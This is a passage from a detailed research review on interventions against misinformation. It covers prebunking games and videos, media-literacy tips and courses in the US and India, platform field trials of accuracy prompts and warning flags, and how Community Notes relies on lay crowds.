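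If those figures were accurate, the briefing would remove most of the difference between the parties. But only 145 people received the full briefing, which leaves few in each party, and the effects did not differ significantly between parties (p = 0.58). The result justifies a larger trial, but it does not show that prebunking works best on Republicans. The pattern could also arise simply because people who start with lower scores have more room to improve.

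In an experiment reported in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (2024), people were more easily misled by non-political falsehoods when these appeared to come from outlets on their own political side. Playing an inoculation game improved their ability to tell true from false and made them less susceptible to falsehoods from those outlets. This suggests that prebunking can help people question outlets they normally trust, but it doesn't show that they would be equally willing to question a false story that flatters their party.

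### Fading and boosters

Most prebunking experiments measure results straight after the intervention, as 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis did. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for weeks in three experiments with 151, 194 and 170 participants. In the first two, some participants played Bad News and others played Tetris.

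In the first experiment, participants rated news items immediately after the game and again after one, five and 13 weeks. Compared with their ratings before the game, Bad News players continued to rate false items as less reliable than Tetris players did. In the second experiment, participants took no tests between the day of the game and a follow-up nine weeks later, when the effect was no longer significant. The third experiment used different items at follow-up and still found lower ratings of false news after one week.

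The repeated tests probably acted as boosters by making players recall and practise what they had learned. Testing alone would not explain the difference between the groups, because Tetris players took the same tests. A short quiz every few weeks might therefore prolong the effect of a game or video. But the comparison is indirect, because Maertens and colleagues did not randomly assign people to frequent or infrequent testing within one experiment.

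Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-scored the first two experiments and found no improvement in AUC at any point. The boosters instead preserved a tendency to call items false, which lasted for 13 weeks with repeated testing and faded by nine weeks without it.

In supplementary results from Maertens (2020), the average rating that 58 Bad News players gave to true items fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7. Maertens cautions that there were too few true items to measure this reliably, and notes that a related study found higher ratings of true news after the game.

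People's judgement can also improve later for reasons unrelated to prebunking. One week after playing Go Viral!, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones than before, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up used different headlines, which may have been easier to judge.

The network meta-analysis raises a similar problem. Its summary reports that people's judgement improved after three to four weeks. But the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* suggests that d' rose by 0.18 over four weeks without an intervention, and that the change among inoculated people was 0.22 lower than that. Inoculated people's judgement would then be no better than it was immediately after the intervention.

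Biddlestone and colleagues recommend research on whether repeated prebunking can sustain the gains they found in the European surveys. Such trials will need plenty of unfamiliar true stories as well as false ones. Otherwise, repeated prebunking that only renews people's suspicion could appear to renew their ability to tell true stories from false ones.

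## Trials of media-literacy tips and courses

Many governments have adopted media-literacy teaching. New Jersey requires it from kindergarten onwards, and UNESCO, the UN's education agency, rolled out 26 programmes across 59 countries in 2022 and 2023. These are usually courses in which a teacher revisits the same lessons over weeks or months. Researchers have mostly tested much shorter training. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists six experiments on media, news or digital literacy in which the training ranged from reading one tweet to a one-hour session. A result for a list of tips is therefore a poor guide to what a school course can do.

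### Lists of tips

In April 2017 Facebook put ten "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of shocking headlines. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested these tips on 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. It also tested a six-tip version in India during the 2019 general election, on 3,273 people surveyed online and 3,744 people interviewed in person in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh.

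The table shows the share of headlines that people rated somewhat or very accurate, without and with the tips. The d' values are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded percentages.

| | Mainstream headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, straight away | 57% → 55% | 32% → 24% | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| United States, about three weeks later | 59% → 57% | 33% → 29% | 0.67 → 0.73 |
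| India, online sample, straight away | 63% → 60% | 49% → 44% | 0.36 → 0.40 |

The tips made Americans better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, and slightly more doubtful of both. The gap between their average ratings of the two kinds of headline widened by 26.5%. About a third of that increase remained after three weeks.

In the Indian online sample, the gap widened by about 17%, a statistically significant change, but d' hardly changed, so most of the effect looks like extra doubt. In the United States, the tips lowered ratings most for headlines that people already found implausible (a correlation of 0.79), as expected if readers apply the advice selectively. There was no such pattern in India, which also suggests extra doubt. Guess and colleagues detected no effect in India at the follow-up a few weeks later.

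The tips had no measurable effect in the rural sample. Only 11% of these participants used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online sample, and interviewers read the headlines aloud, so the task may have seemed strange to them. However, the difference in discernment gains between the two Indian samples was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the tips helped rural participants less than online ones.

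It is also unclear how much tips change what people do. Guess and colleagues found no measurable effect on visits to false news sites among the Americans who shared their browsing records, and no clear effect on willingness to share false headlines. (The megastudy described earlier also tested tips, and a later section covers tips sent through Facebook Messenger in Kenya and Nigeria.)

### An hour of training at home

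If people need practice as well as advice, an hour with a trainer should help more than a list of tips. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested such training on 1,224 people in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, during the 2019 election. Trained interviewers visited participants at home and showed them how to trace a photograph with a reverse image search and how to use a fact-checking website. They then debunked four viral political stories and left a flyer with six tips. The control group learned about plastic pollution.

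About two weeks later, interviewers returned and asked everyone to judge 12 false stories and two true ones. On average, the training had not significantly improved people's ability to spot the false ones. Badrinathan (2020), a working-paper version of the study, reports that participants recognised about 10 of the 12, which left little room for improvement. The lesson may also have faded, since nearly everyone had rejected the debunked stories right after the visit.

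The training affected supporters and opponents of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) differently, which the average does not show. Of six false stories that favoured the BJP, trained opponents of the party identified 0.28 more than untrained opponents, while trained supporters identified 0.14 fewer than untrained supporters. That is about five more per hundred stories among opponents and two fewer per hundred among supporters. Badrinathan attributes the pattern to motivated reasoning, which the election may have intensified.

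This is one of the few results in the field that looks like backfire, but I would not rely on it heavily because the effects are small and did not appear for stories that hurt the BJP.

Without any training, BJP supporters were also better than other participants at spotting false stories. The visits were openly political, since half of the trained participants watched an interviewer debunk four stories that favoured the BJP during a campaign.

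### Courses over weeks or months

Amar and colleagues, including Badrinathan, later returned to Bihar to test a much longer programme that avoided politics. They recruited 13,592 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 18, in 583 villages. In half of the villages, pupils took four 90-minute lessons on health misinformation over 14 weeks. They learned how biases affect judgement and how to check sources, and acted out conversations with relatives who share false claims. Pupils in the other villages took lessons in conversational English.

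After the course, pupils judged four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. The course improved their discernment by 0.32 standard deviations when they judged accuracy and by 0.21 when they decided what to share. About four months later, Amar and colleagues tested a random subsample of 2,059 pupils by phone. The gain on health claims was still 0.26, and pupils were 0.31 better at telling true political stories from false ones, although the lessons had not covered politics. The pupils' parents had also improved at judging health claims, by 0.27.

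The health test has the same weakness as some of the Bad News studies, since its true claims included "smoking causes lung cancer", which nearly everyone already believed. The political test is more convincing because all its stories were new to the study, and trained pupils were more likely to reject the false ones while their belief in the true ones barely changed (−0.01).

Some of the benefit may have come from the teachers. Amar and colleagues hired separate teachers for the two courses, and those who taught media literacy included journalists and fact-checkers. The team also held the lessons in well-equipped libraries and offered a government certificate, so an ordinary school might not get the same results. The full cost was about $4.84 per pupil. Amar and colleagues estimate it would fall below $1 with existing schoolteachers, excluding course development.

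American researchers have tested a course on lateral reading, which means leaving a website to see what other sources say about it. Professional fact-checkers work this way, while Facebook's tips mostly ask people to look harder at the story itself. The difference matters when a site looks respectable. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose website describes it as a non-profit organisation working to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that large food companies back it.

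About 500 high school students in a Midwestern city took part in the trial, and half of them had six 50-minute lessons during a government course. By the end of the semester, these students doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but they still earned only half of the possible points. Andrews calls the trial randomised, but *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a "matched/control design". If the researchers matched classes instead of assigning them at random, other differences between the classes could explain part of the gain.

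Adults rarely sit through courses, so a team in South Africa sent them regular fact-checks instead. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, which sent participants three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Some people received short texts and others podcasts. The sample was 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*.

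Participants became better at judging stories that the fact-checks had not covered, mainly because they doubted false stories more. Their belief in true stories did not change consistently. The short texts worked at least as well as the podcasts. People who received the texts also became more favourable towards the government, whereas American fact-checks of Trump did not change feelings about him. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* reports that participants were also less willing to share social media content.

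Getting people to read the fact-checks was harder. Participants who could earn money by answering quizzes about them engaged much more, and the gains in discernment come from those participants. The programme did not change how much news people got from social media or how often they verified stories. In the registered plan *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, Bowles (2022) set out to measure the effects after three and six months, and again about nine months after the messages ended.

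These programmes had larger or broader effects than tips, but they also differed from tips in content, teachers and participants. In Bihar, pupils seemed to need at least two lessons to benefit. Amar and colleagues caution that this comparison is biased, because pupils who kept attending may have been keener to begin with.

### Why the pooled estimates are so large

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, gives a much rosier picture than the large trials. Its overall effect is 0.60 standard deviations. Much of the contrast depends on the outcome:

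| Outcome | *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* | Large single trials |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false news | 0.27 | 0.20 (US tips), 0.11 (Indian online tips) |
| Discernment | 0.76 | 0.32 (Bihar course) |
| Sharing | 1.04 | 0.21 (Bihar course, sharing discernment) |

The estimates for belief are fairly close, but the one for sharing is hard to accept. It implies that the average trained person does better than about 85% of untrained people, yet the American tips had no clear effect on willingness to share false headlines.

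Small studies probably explain some of this. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 media-literacy experiments and found medians of 517 people and three conditions, or roughly 170 people per condition. A difference between two groups that size is statistically significant only if the estimated effect exceeds about 0.21. If researchers mostly publish significant results, they will publish studies of a programme with a true effect of 0.1 mainly when chance has inflated the estimate. Pooling the studies doesn't remove this bias, and when results vary widely, the usual methods give small studies almost as much weight as large ones.

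There is reason to suspect such selective publication here, but no direct proof. Only 27.5% of the experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed had a preregistered plan, and without one, researchers can more easily drop disappointing outcomes unnoticed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also warns that null results on literacy programmes may remain unpublished.

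The way researchers calculate d can also make it larger. Guess and colleagues calculated theirs from ratings of single headlines, but many studies first average each person's ratings. Suppose ratings of one headline have a standard deviation of 1, and any two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3. An average of ten ratings then has a standard deviation of about 0.61, because averaging cancels out some of the noise. If a programme lowers every rating by 0.2 points, d is 0.2 for single headlines and 0.33 for the averages.

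The 49 experiments tested very different programmes. Effects were larger when programmes had several sessions, when participants were college students rather than adults recruited online, and in cultures less comfortable with uncertainty. A platform that plans to show users a list of tips should expect an effect closer to 0.2 than to 0.60.

### Lost trust in true news

Training can also make people doubt true news, as *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* found in a trial with American adults. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* offers a possible explanation. People usually assume that what others tell them is true, and when experiments make them suspicious, they get better at spotting false messages but worse at recognising true ones.

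*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test, a set of experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On a mock Facebook page, participants saw two posts containing fact-checks, tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated true and false claims. Each intervention had two versions, one following common practice and one that the researchers hoped would cause less doubt. The table shows the statistically significant changes compared with a control group, and a dash means no significant change.

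| What people saw | False claims believed more or less, US | True claims doubted, US | False claims believed more or less, Poland | True claims doubted, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-checks stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips on spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on spotting biased news | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
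| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |

None of the interventions had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. Hoes and colleagues conclude that efforts against misinformation generally make people more sceptical of true information as well. Their results support this for news coverage and some fact-checks, but not for ordinary tips on spotting fake news. However, each group had only about 290 people, too few to detect a rise in scepticism as small as the one Guess and colleagues found among Americans.

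In the United States, only the fact-checks improved discernment, and in Poland none of the interventions did. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the extra doubt had disappeared.

Even a slight loss of belief in true news could matter. If 95 of every 100 stories in a feed are true, as in the earlier example, a reader who responded to the tips as Americans did at first would believe about 0.4 fewer false stories and 1.9 fewer true ones. Pfänder and Altay found that people already err slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

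Guess and colleagues used Americans' browsing records to make a more hopeful estimate. They calculated that people who had seen the tips would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they encountered, compared with 62.9% without the tips. The tips mostly reduced belief in stories from less familiar outlets, while Americans get most of their news from prominent ones. But the estimate relies on a small rise in belief in prominent outlets, which the tips may or may not have caused.

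One possible remedy is to point people towards reliable news as well as warn them about false news. Hoes and colleagues tested tips on bias that taught people to recognise balanced, established outlets, but the tips still increased doubt about true claims. Because they also told people to look out for bias, they are a poor test of advice that concentrates on where to find good reporting. The Bihar course taught pupils whom to trust about health, such as government health workers. Four months later, pupils distrusted unreliable sources more but did not trust reliable ones more.

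Media-literacy efforts do not always reduce trust in real news. The American tips made people more willing to share mainstream news, although they rated it slightly less accurate. In a Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, the intervention still reduced belief in false political news after four weeks (d = 0.27) and had no effect on belief in true political news.

### Political differences

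Few of these studies could have detected a difference between political groups. In the experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed, 73.9% did not report participants' political ideology. A typical experiment had about 170 people per condition. If half of them supported each party, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between the parties only if that difference were at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is three times the overall effect of the American tips.

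Guess and colleagues' American trial was much larger, but given its margin of error, it could reliably detect a difference between parties only if that difference were nearly two-thirds as large as the tips' overall effect on false headlines. The researchers mainly tested whether the tips worked better on headlines that went against people's politics. They found no consistent evidence of this in either country, which is mildly reassuring, since people could have used the tips only to dismiss the other side's news.

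In Hungary, discernment improved clearly for pro-government news (d = 0.23) but not clearly for pro-opposition news (d = 0.10). The difference may be due to chance, and because these figures compare types of news, they don't show whether the effect differed between groups of voters.

The Bihar course had by far the largest sample of any programme here, and its effects did not vary with party. But because the state government was involved, the researchers could not ask families which party they supported, so they estimated it by asking local leaders how each sub-caste in the village had voted. Many of those estimates must have been wrong for individual households, which makes any real party difference look smaller. The course may have avoided the partisan reaction that Badrinathan found because it kept politics out of the classroom, but it also taught teenagers instead of adults, lasted months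 instead of an hour, and did not take place in the final weeks of an election campaign.

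## Field trials on live social media platforms

Field trials on live platforms test what a message can achieve in the few seconds of attention a platform usually gets from a user, whereas a school can require pupils to sit through a course. Users see the message in their ordinary feeds, alongside everything else there, and often don't know they are in a study. In some trials, researchers can also record what people share instead of asking what they would share.

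Field trials also have substantial limitations. The platform's advertising system largely decides who sees the message, and users can scroll past it. Researchers can often ask only one question, and the few people who answer may be unrepresentative. To measure real sharing, researchers have to classify huge numbers of posts automatically, often by the website they link to rather than the claim they make. Sharing is also a poor measure of belief, because most people share only a small fraction of what they see.

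### Accuracy advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports by far the largest tests of accuracy prompts. A team at Meta ran the first on 33,043,471 American Facebook users in early 2023. Over three weeks, users in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts in place of ordinary ads. Some saw tips on thinking before sharing, some a nine-second video, and others a mix that included a poll about how important accuracy was to them. A post counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

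The prompts had a detectable effect only on the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. In the hour after the first advertisement, these prior sharers were 2.6% less likely to share misinformation than prior sharers in the control group. How many people that represents depends on how many would have shared misinformation anyway. The published counts show that 2.19% of prior sharers in the control group did so within the hour, which gives these figures:

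| People sharing misinformation within the hour, per 100,000 users | Control group | After a prompt | Sharers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior sharers | 2,190 | 2,133 | 57 |
| All users in the trial | 213 | 209 | 4 |

The 95% confidence interval for prior sharers runs from 18 to 96 people per 100,000. The first advertisement stopped roughly 600 of the 16.5 million users in the treatment group from sharing misinformation in the following hour.

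Some of them may have just shared it later. Over the full three weeks, about 72.5% of prior sharers in both groups shared misinformation at least once, and the prompts had no significant effect. Lin and Pennycook conclude that a reminder probably doesn't work much beyond the browsing session in which people see it. The effect seems to have been specific to misinformation. In the first hour, prior sharers posted about 2.9% fewer pieces of misinformation, while their other posts fell by a non-significant 0.6%.

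An academic team tested more frequent reminders on Twitter. Its three main experiments covered 75,763 active users in the United States and Canada who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, mentioned the "deep state", or used hashtags from a Canadian protest against COVID-19 policies. The treatment group was due to see about three reminders a day for 8 to 22 days. These were drawn from 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them.

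Users assigned to the prompts retweeted 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of them saw an advertisement from the campaign. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, the reduction among those who saw one was about 6.3%. Both figures measure retweets, so they don't show how many people stopped sharing low-quality content. The effect did not fade during the campaign.

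The Twitter result is less secure than it first appears. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality links, found no significant effect, and neither did an analysis that pooled all four experiments. Lin and Pennycook argue that prompts cannot reduce sharing among people who were not going to share misinformation anyway. This is plausible and fits the Facebook result, but the team chose how to combine the experiments after collecting the data. The prompts also did not significantly change the proportion of retweets with low-quality links, an outcome the team had planned to report.

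Even a small reduction could matter on a large platform, since each unshared post has fewer chances to reach others. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Lin told Glauser (2026) that prompts designed to reach more people over longer periods could have a much larger effect. Pop-ups, for instance, would be harder to ignore than advertisements, but nobody has yet shown that they would work better at this scale.

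### Two prebunking campaigns that did not change sharing

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested whether prebunking changes what people share. They ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, in September 2021 and September 2022, using a list of 967,640 accounts. They planned to show the treatment group a 30-second video about emotionally manipulative language and the control group a video about how children learn. They then tracked what the accounts posted and retweeted.

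The researchers found no meaningful change. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considered unreliable. In the second, the video did not reduce posts expressing anger, fear or sadness. The few significant differences were the opposite of the intended effect, and the researchers attribute them to chance.

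This is weak evidence that the video has no effect, because so few people saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and replaced the rest with similar accounts. Only about a quarter of the targeted users saw a video, so at most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers tracked had seen one. The researchers could not tell who they were.

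If the video had reduced links to unreliable sites by 6% among people who saw it, the reduction across the whole treatment group would have been only 0.45%, taking the share of unreliable links from 0.470% to about 0.468%. The choice of accounts may have weakened the test further, because they belonged to followers of people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation, and many of these followers may have shared little misinformation themselves.

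Roozenbeek and colleagues also showed how easily such noisy data can produce a false positive. They compared the groups over periods ranging from the whole study to an hour either side of the campaign's start. Effects were significant in some periods but not others, and sometimes changed direction. Results from a second statistical method contradicted those from the first. They therefore advise researchers to decide in advance how long an effect should last and to keep to that plan.

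This warning also applies to the Facebook trial, where the prompts had a significant effect over one hour but not over three weeks. However, Lin and Pennycook report both results, and it is reasonable to expect a reminder to work within a single browsing session. The finding would be much stronger if it were replicated with the one-hour period specified in advance.

Finally, Roozenbeek and colleagues argue that sharing may be the wrong test for prebunking. A video can change what someone shares only if it reaches a person who would otherwise have unintentionally shared misinformation, and that person watches it, learns from it and remembers it when the misinformation appears. Perhaps few users meet all these conditions. A video could still help the much larger number of people who see false stories and never share them, but a study of retweets would not measure that benefit.

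### Prebunking videos on YouTube and Instagram

Other campaigns have tested whether viewers learn to recognise manipulation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran two 90-second videos as YouTube advertisements. One was about emotional language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) report in *‘Prebunking’ on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* that YouTube showed the videos to five million people, about one million of whom watched them.

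Within 24 hours of showing the videos, YouTube asked a random 30% of viewers which manipulation technique, if any, a headline contained. Each person saw one headline and chose from four answers. One headline claimed that people had to choose between better education and tackling street crime. The researchers compared the answers of 11,432 viewers with those of 11,200 demographically similar people who had not seen the videos.

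Viewers were about 5% to 10% better at naming the technique, according to a later summary by some of the same researchers. The standardised effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, a counterpart of Cohen's d for comparing two percentages. If about half of people answer correctly without seeing a video, that is a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The effect fell just short of 0.10, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

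Every headline in the test used one of the two techniques, so someone who had just learned the term "false dichotomy" and applied it to every headline would have scored well. The result shows that viewers remembered something from the video for up to a day, but it doesn't show whether they could tell manipulative headlines from ordinary ones.

van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a much larger effect on Instagram. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, a poll asked viewers and a control group to identify the manipulation technique in another invented headline.

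| | Viewers who answered correctly | Control group who answered correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poll (403 people per group) | 59.6% | 38.2% | 21 points |
| Five months later (244 viewers, 432 controls) | 66.4% | 44.0% | 22 points |

The two groups were not really comparable, so the video may not have caused these gaps. If it did, it would be one of the most successful interventions in the field. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers reserved users born in April, July or October for the control group, which would be a reasonable substitute. But they then polled only the viewers who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and applied no such filter to the control group. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it.

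The five-month result does little to settle this. The stable gap could mean that viewers remembered the lesson, or that the two groups differed from the start. In earlier research, the effect of the 2022 video on emotional language faded within 48 hours, so it would be surprising if learning from a 19-second video lasted five months undiminished. The follow-up also probably reached mostly different people from the first poll.

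The poll was very limited, with one question, two possible answers ("fearmongering" and "false dilemma") and a response rate below 1%. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many people may have misunderstood the headline or the terms. Viewers had just watched an example of fearmongering, which could have helped them choose the right label without improving their judgement of real news.

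In the first poll, viewers were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%). The same self-selection could explain that difference. Such videos are cheap to distribute, however, and this campaign cost $8.25 per thousand times the ad appeared. Google's Jigsaw unit, which promotes prebunking, funded the study.

### Prompts, tips and warning flags in Kenya and Nigeria

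Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, compared several methods on Facebook Messenger. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements. A chatbot then showed participants actual posts about COVID-19 prevention and cures and asked whether they wanted to share each one publicly or privately. The study falls between a survey and a field trial because participants stayed on a platform they already used, but they knew they were in a study and did not actually share the false posts.

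The first stage tested 40 combinations of methods on 4,761 people, and an algorithm gradually assigned more participants to the combinations that were working best. The second stage tested the most promising methods on 10,531 new participants. The control group wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones.

| Method | Change in willingness to share false posts, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
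|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Facebook's tips | −2.0 | −4.1 to 0.2 |
| Fact-check warning on false posts | −0.6 | −2.8 to 1.6 |
| Related articles beside false posts | +0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 |

The accuracy prompt reduced willingness to share false posts by 4.9% in relative terms, and none of the methods significantly changed willingness to share true posts. The estimated reduction from tips was nearly as large but not statistically significant. An earlier draft by Offer-Westort and colleagues, *Battling the Coronavirus ‘Infodemic’ Among Social Media Users in Africa* (2023), reported a significant 7.5% reduction from tips, so the evidence for tips depends on the details of the analysis.

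Different people seemed to benefit from different methods. Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first-stage data to predict whether each person would respond better to the prompt or to tips, and estimated that giving everyone the better match would reduce sharing of false information by 7%. People who did better with tips tended to have weaker digital skills, which suggests that tips can teach something to people who lack those skills. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

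In American experiments by Martel and Rand, warning labels reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 25%, whereas the Messenger results for warning flags rule out a reduction of much more than 6%. Perhaps the flags were less noticeable in a chat window, or participants had less reason to care what the fact-checkers thought, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Flags may also do more when a platform combines them with other measures. Lin and Pennycook examined false posts that frequent sharers of misinformation had reshared during the Facebook trial. Resharing almost stopped once fact-checkers had identified a post as false. But Facebook also warns people who try to share such posts and may show them to fewer users, and old posts lose popularity anyway. The drop in resharing does not show what flags achieve alone.

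### Why effects shrink outside surveys

The same methods usually have smaller effects on platforms than in surveys:

| Method and outcome | Survey experiments | Live platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts, sharing of misinformation | 9–10% reduction | 2.6% reduction (Facebook), 3.7% (Twitter) |
| Video on false dichotomies, recognising the technique | d = 0.68 | h = 0.13 (YouTube) |
| Video on emotional language, recognising the technique | d = 0.49 and 0.67 | h = 0.05 (YouTube) |
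| Video on emotional language, quality of sharing | d = 0.21 and 0.34 | No measurable change (Twitter) |

These comparisons are rough because the prebunking surveys averaged each person's ratings of several posts, which tends to make d larger, while the YouTube study used one question. The Instagram study is an exception, with an h of 0.43, but it included only people who had chosen to watch.

Inattention could explain much of the gap for accuracy prompts. If a prompt reduced false sharing by 10% among people who noticed it, and only a quarter of users noticed, the average reduction would be 2.5%, close to what Meta found. Nobody knows how many users noticed the advertisements, but few may have, since in a follow-up survey the treatment group was only 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to remember thinking about accuracy on Facebook. Errors in classifying posts also make real effects look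 smaller, and people may be poor at predicting what they would share.

Prebunking may teach people to recognise manipulation when they are asked about it in a survey, but not to look for it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, using the same video on emotional language. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and had to watch either this video or an unrelated one partway through.

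The video had essentially no effect on whether people liked or shared emotional tweets when the feed contained real tweets. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was either an invented example of emotional manipulation or a neutral version of one (d = 0.16). Everyone had to watch the video, so these results can't be due to people skipping it.

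The experiments with real tweets are not decisive, because emotional posts are often truthful and a viewer who understood the lesson might reasonably share a truthful one. The result of the experiment with several techniques is harder to dismiss, because its posts included the kind of emotional manipulation that the video described. Together with the Twitter campaigns, it suggests that people do not readily apply a lesson about manipulation unless something reminds them.

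### Political differences

Field trials provide little evidence on whether these methods work equally well across political groups. Meta's team found no significant differences by age, gender or education on Facebook, but Lin and Pennycook report no comparison by party. The Twitter prebunking campaigns and the Instagram study did not measure politics, and the published YouTube results are not broken down by political group. The surveys behind the YouTube campaign found no consistent difference by ideology, but they don't show whether people with different political views were equally willing to watch the advertisements.

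The Twitter accuracy campaign is the best evidence on whether prompts work for both American parties. Researchers inferred users' politics from the politicians and organisations they followed, and found no significant difference in the prompts' effect on Democrats and Republicans. However, the margin of error on that difference was about 5 percentage points, larger than the overall 3.7% effect, so the prompts could have worked considerably better for one party without the researchers detecting it. Republicans outnumbered Democrats about three to one among users whose party could be inferred, so the overall reduction is unlikely to have come only from Democrats.

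In Kenya and Nigeria, supporters of the governing party were willing to share 52.9% of false posts without any intervention, compared with 43.9% for everyone else. Governing-party supporters were also somewhat more common among people who responded better to tips than to prompts. But that group also differed from other people in digital skills, so the result is not good evidence that party loyalty determines which method works.

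## How Community Notes works and what it does to false posts

Community Notes puts a correction directly under a misleading post, whereas the reminders and videos in the field trials appeared at arbitrary moments and didn't address specific posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, so the system depends on ordinary people being able to check claims about as well as professionals can.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

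A 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, summarised in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), found that a small, politically balanced crowd of lay people can match professional fact-checkers on contested political news. Individuals are much less reliable. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* explains that a diverse group does better because its members' errors and biases can offset each other.

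A crowd's political balance matters because averaging reduces independent errors but doesn't remove a bias that most of the crowd shares. Suppose people score a story's accuracy from 0 to 1, and their personal errors have a standard deviation of 0.30. If those errors are independent, the average of ten people's scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Now suppose that left-leaning people also score the story 0.10 too high because it suits them, and right-leaning people score it 0.10 too low. A crowd that is 80% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning will score it 0.06 too high on average, however large the crowd is. In an evenly split crowd, the two biases cancel out.

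There is also some evidence that crowds and fact-checkers agree outside experiments. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study by Zhao and Naaman, who found that crowd-checking and traditional fact-checking projects in Taiwan largely agreed. However, agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of accuracy, and it varies with the kind of expert. In research that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts.

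A bigger problem is that volunteers on X decide for themselves whether to take part and what to rate, while researchers can choose a balanced crowd and assign what it rates. In the early days of Community Notes, contributors tended to rate notes by political allies as helpful and notes by opponents as unhelpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). A simple vote would therefore favour whichever side had more raters.

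### From proposal to display

New contributors start by rating other people's notes and can write their own only after enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual status. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading then writes a short explanation, often with a link to a source. The odds that a rater finds a note helpful are 2.33 times higher when the note has an external link. Links to highly biased sources, on either side, make notes less helpful.

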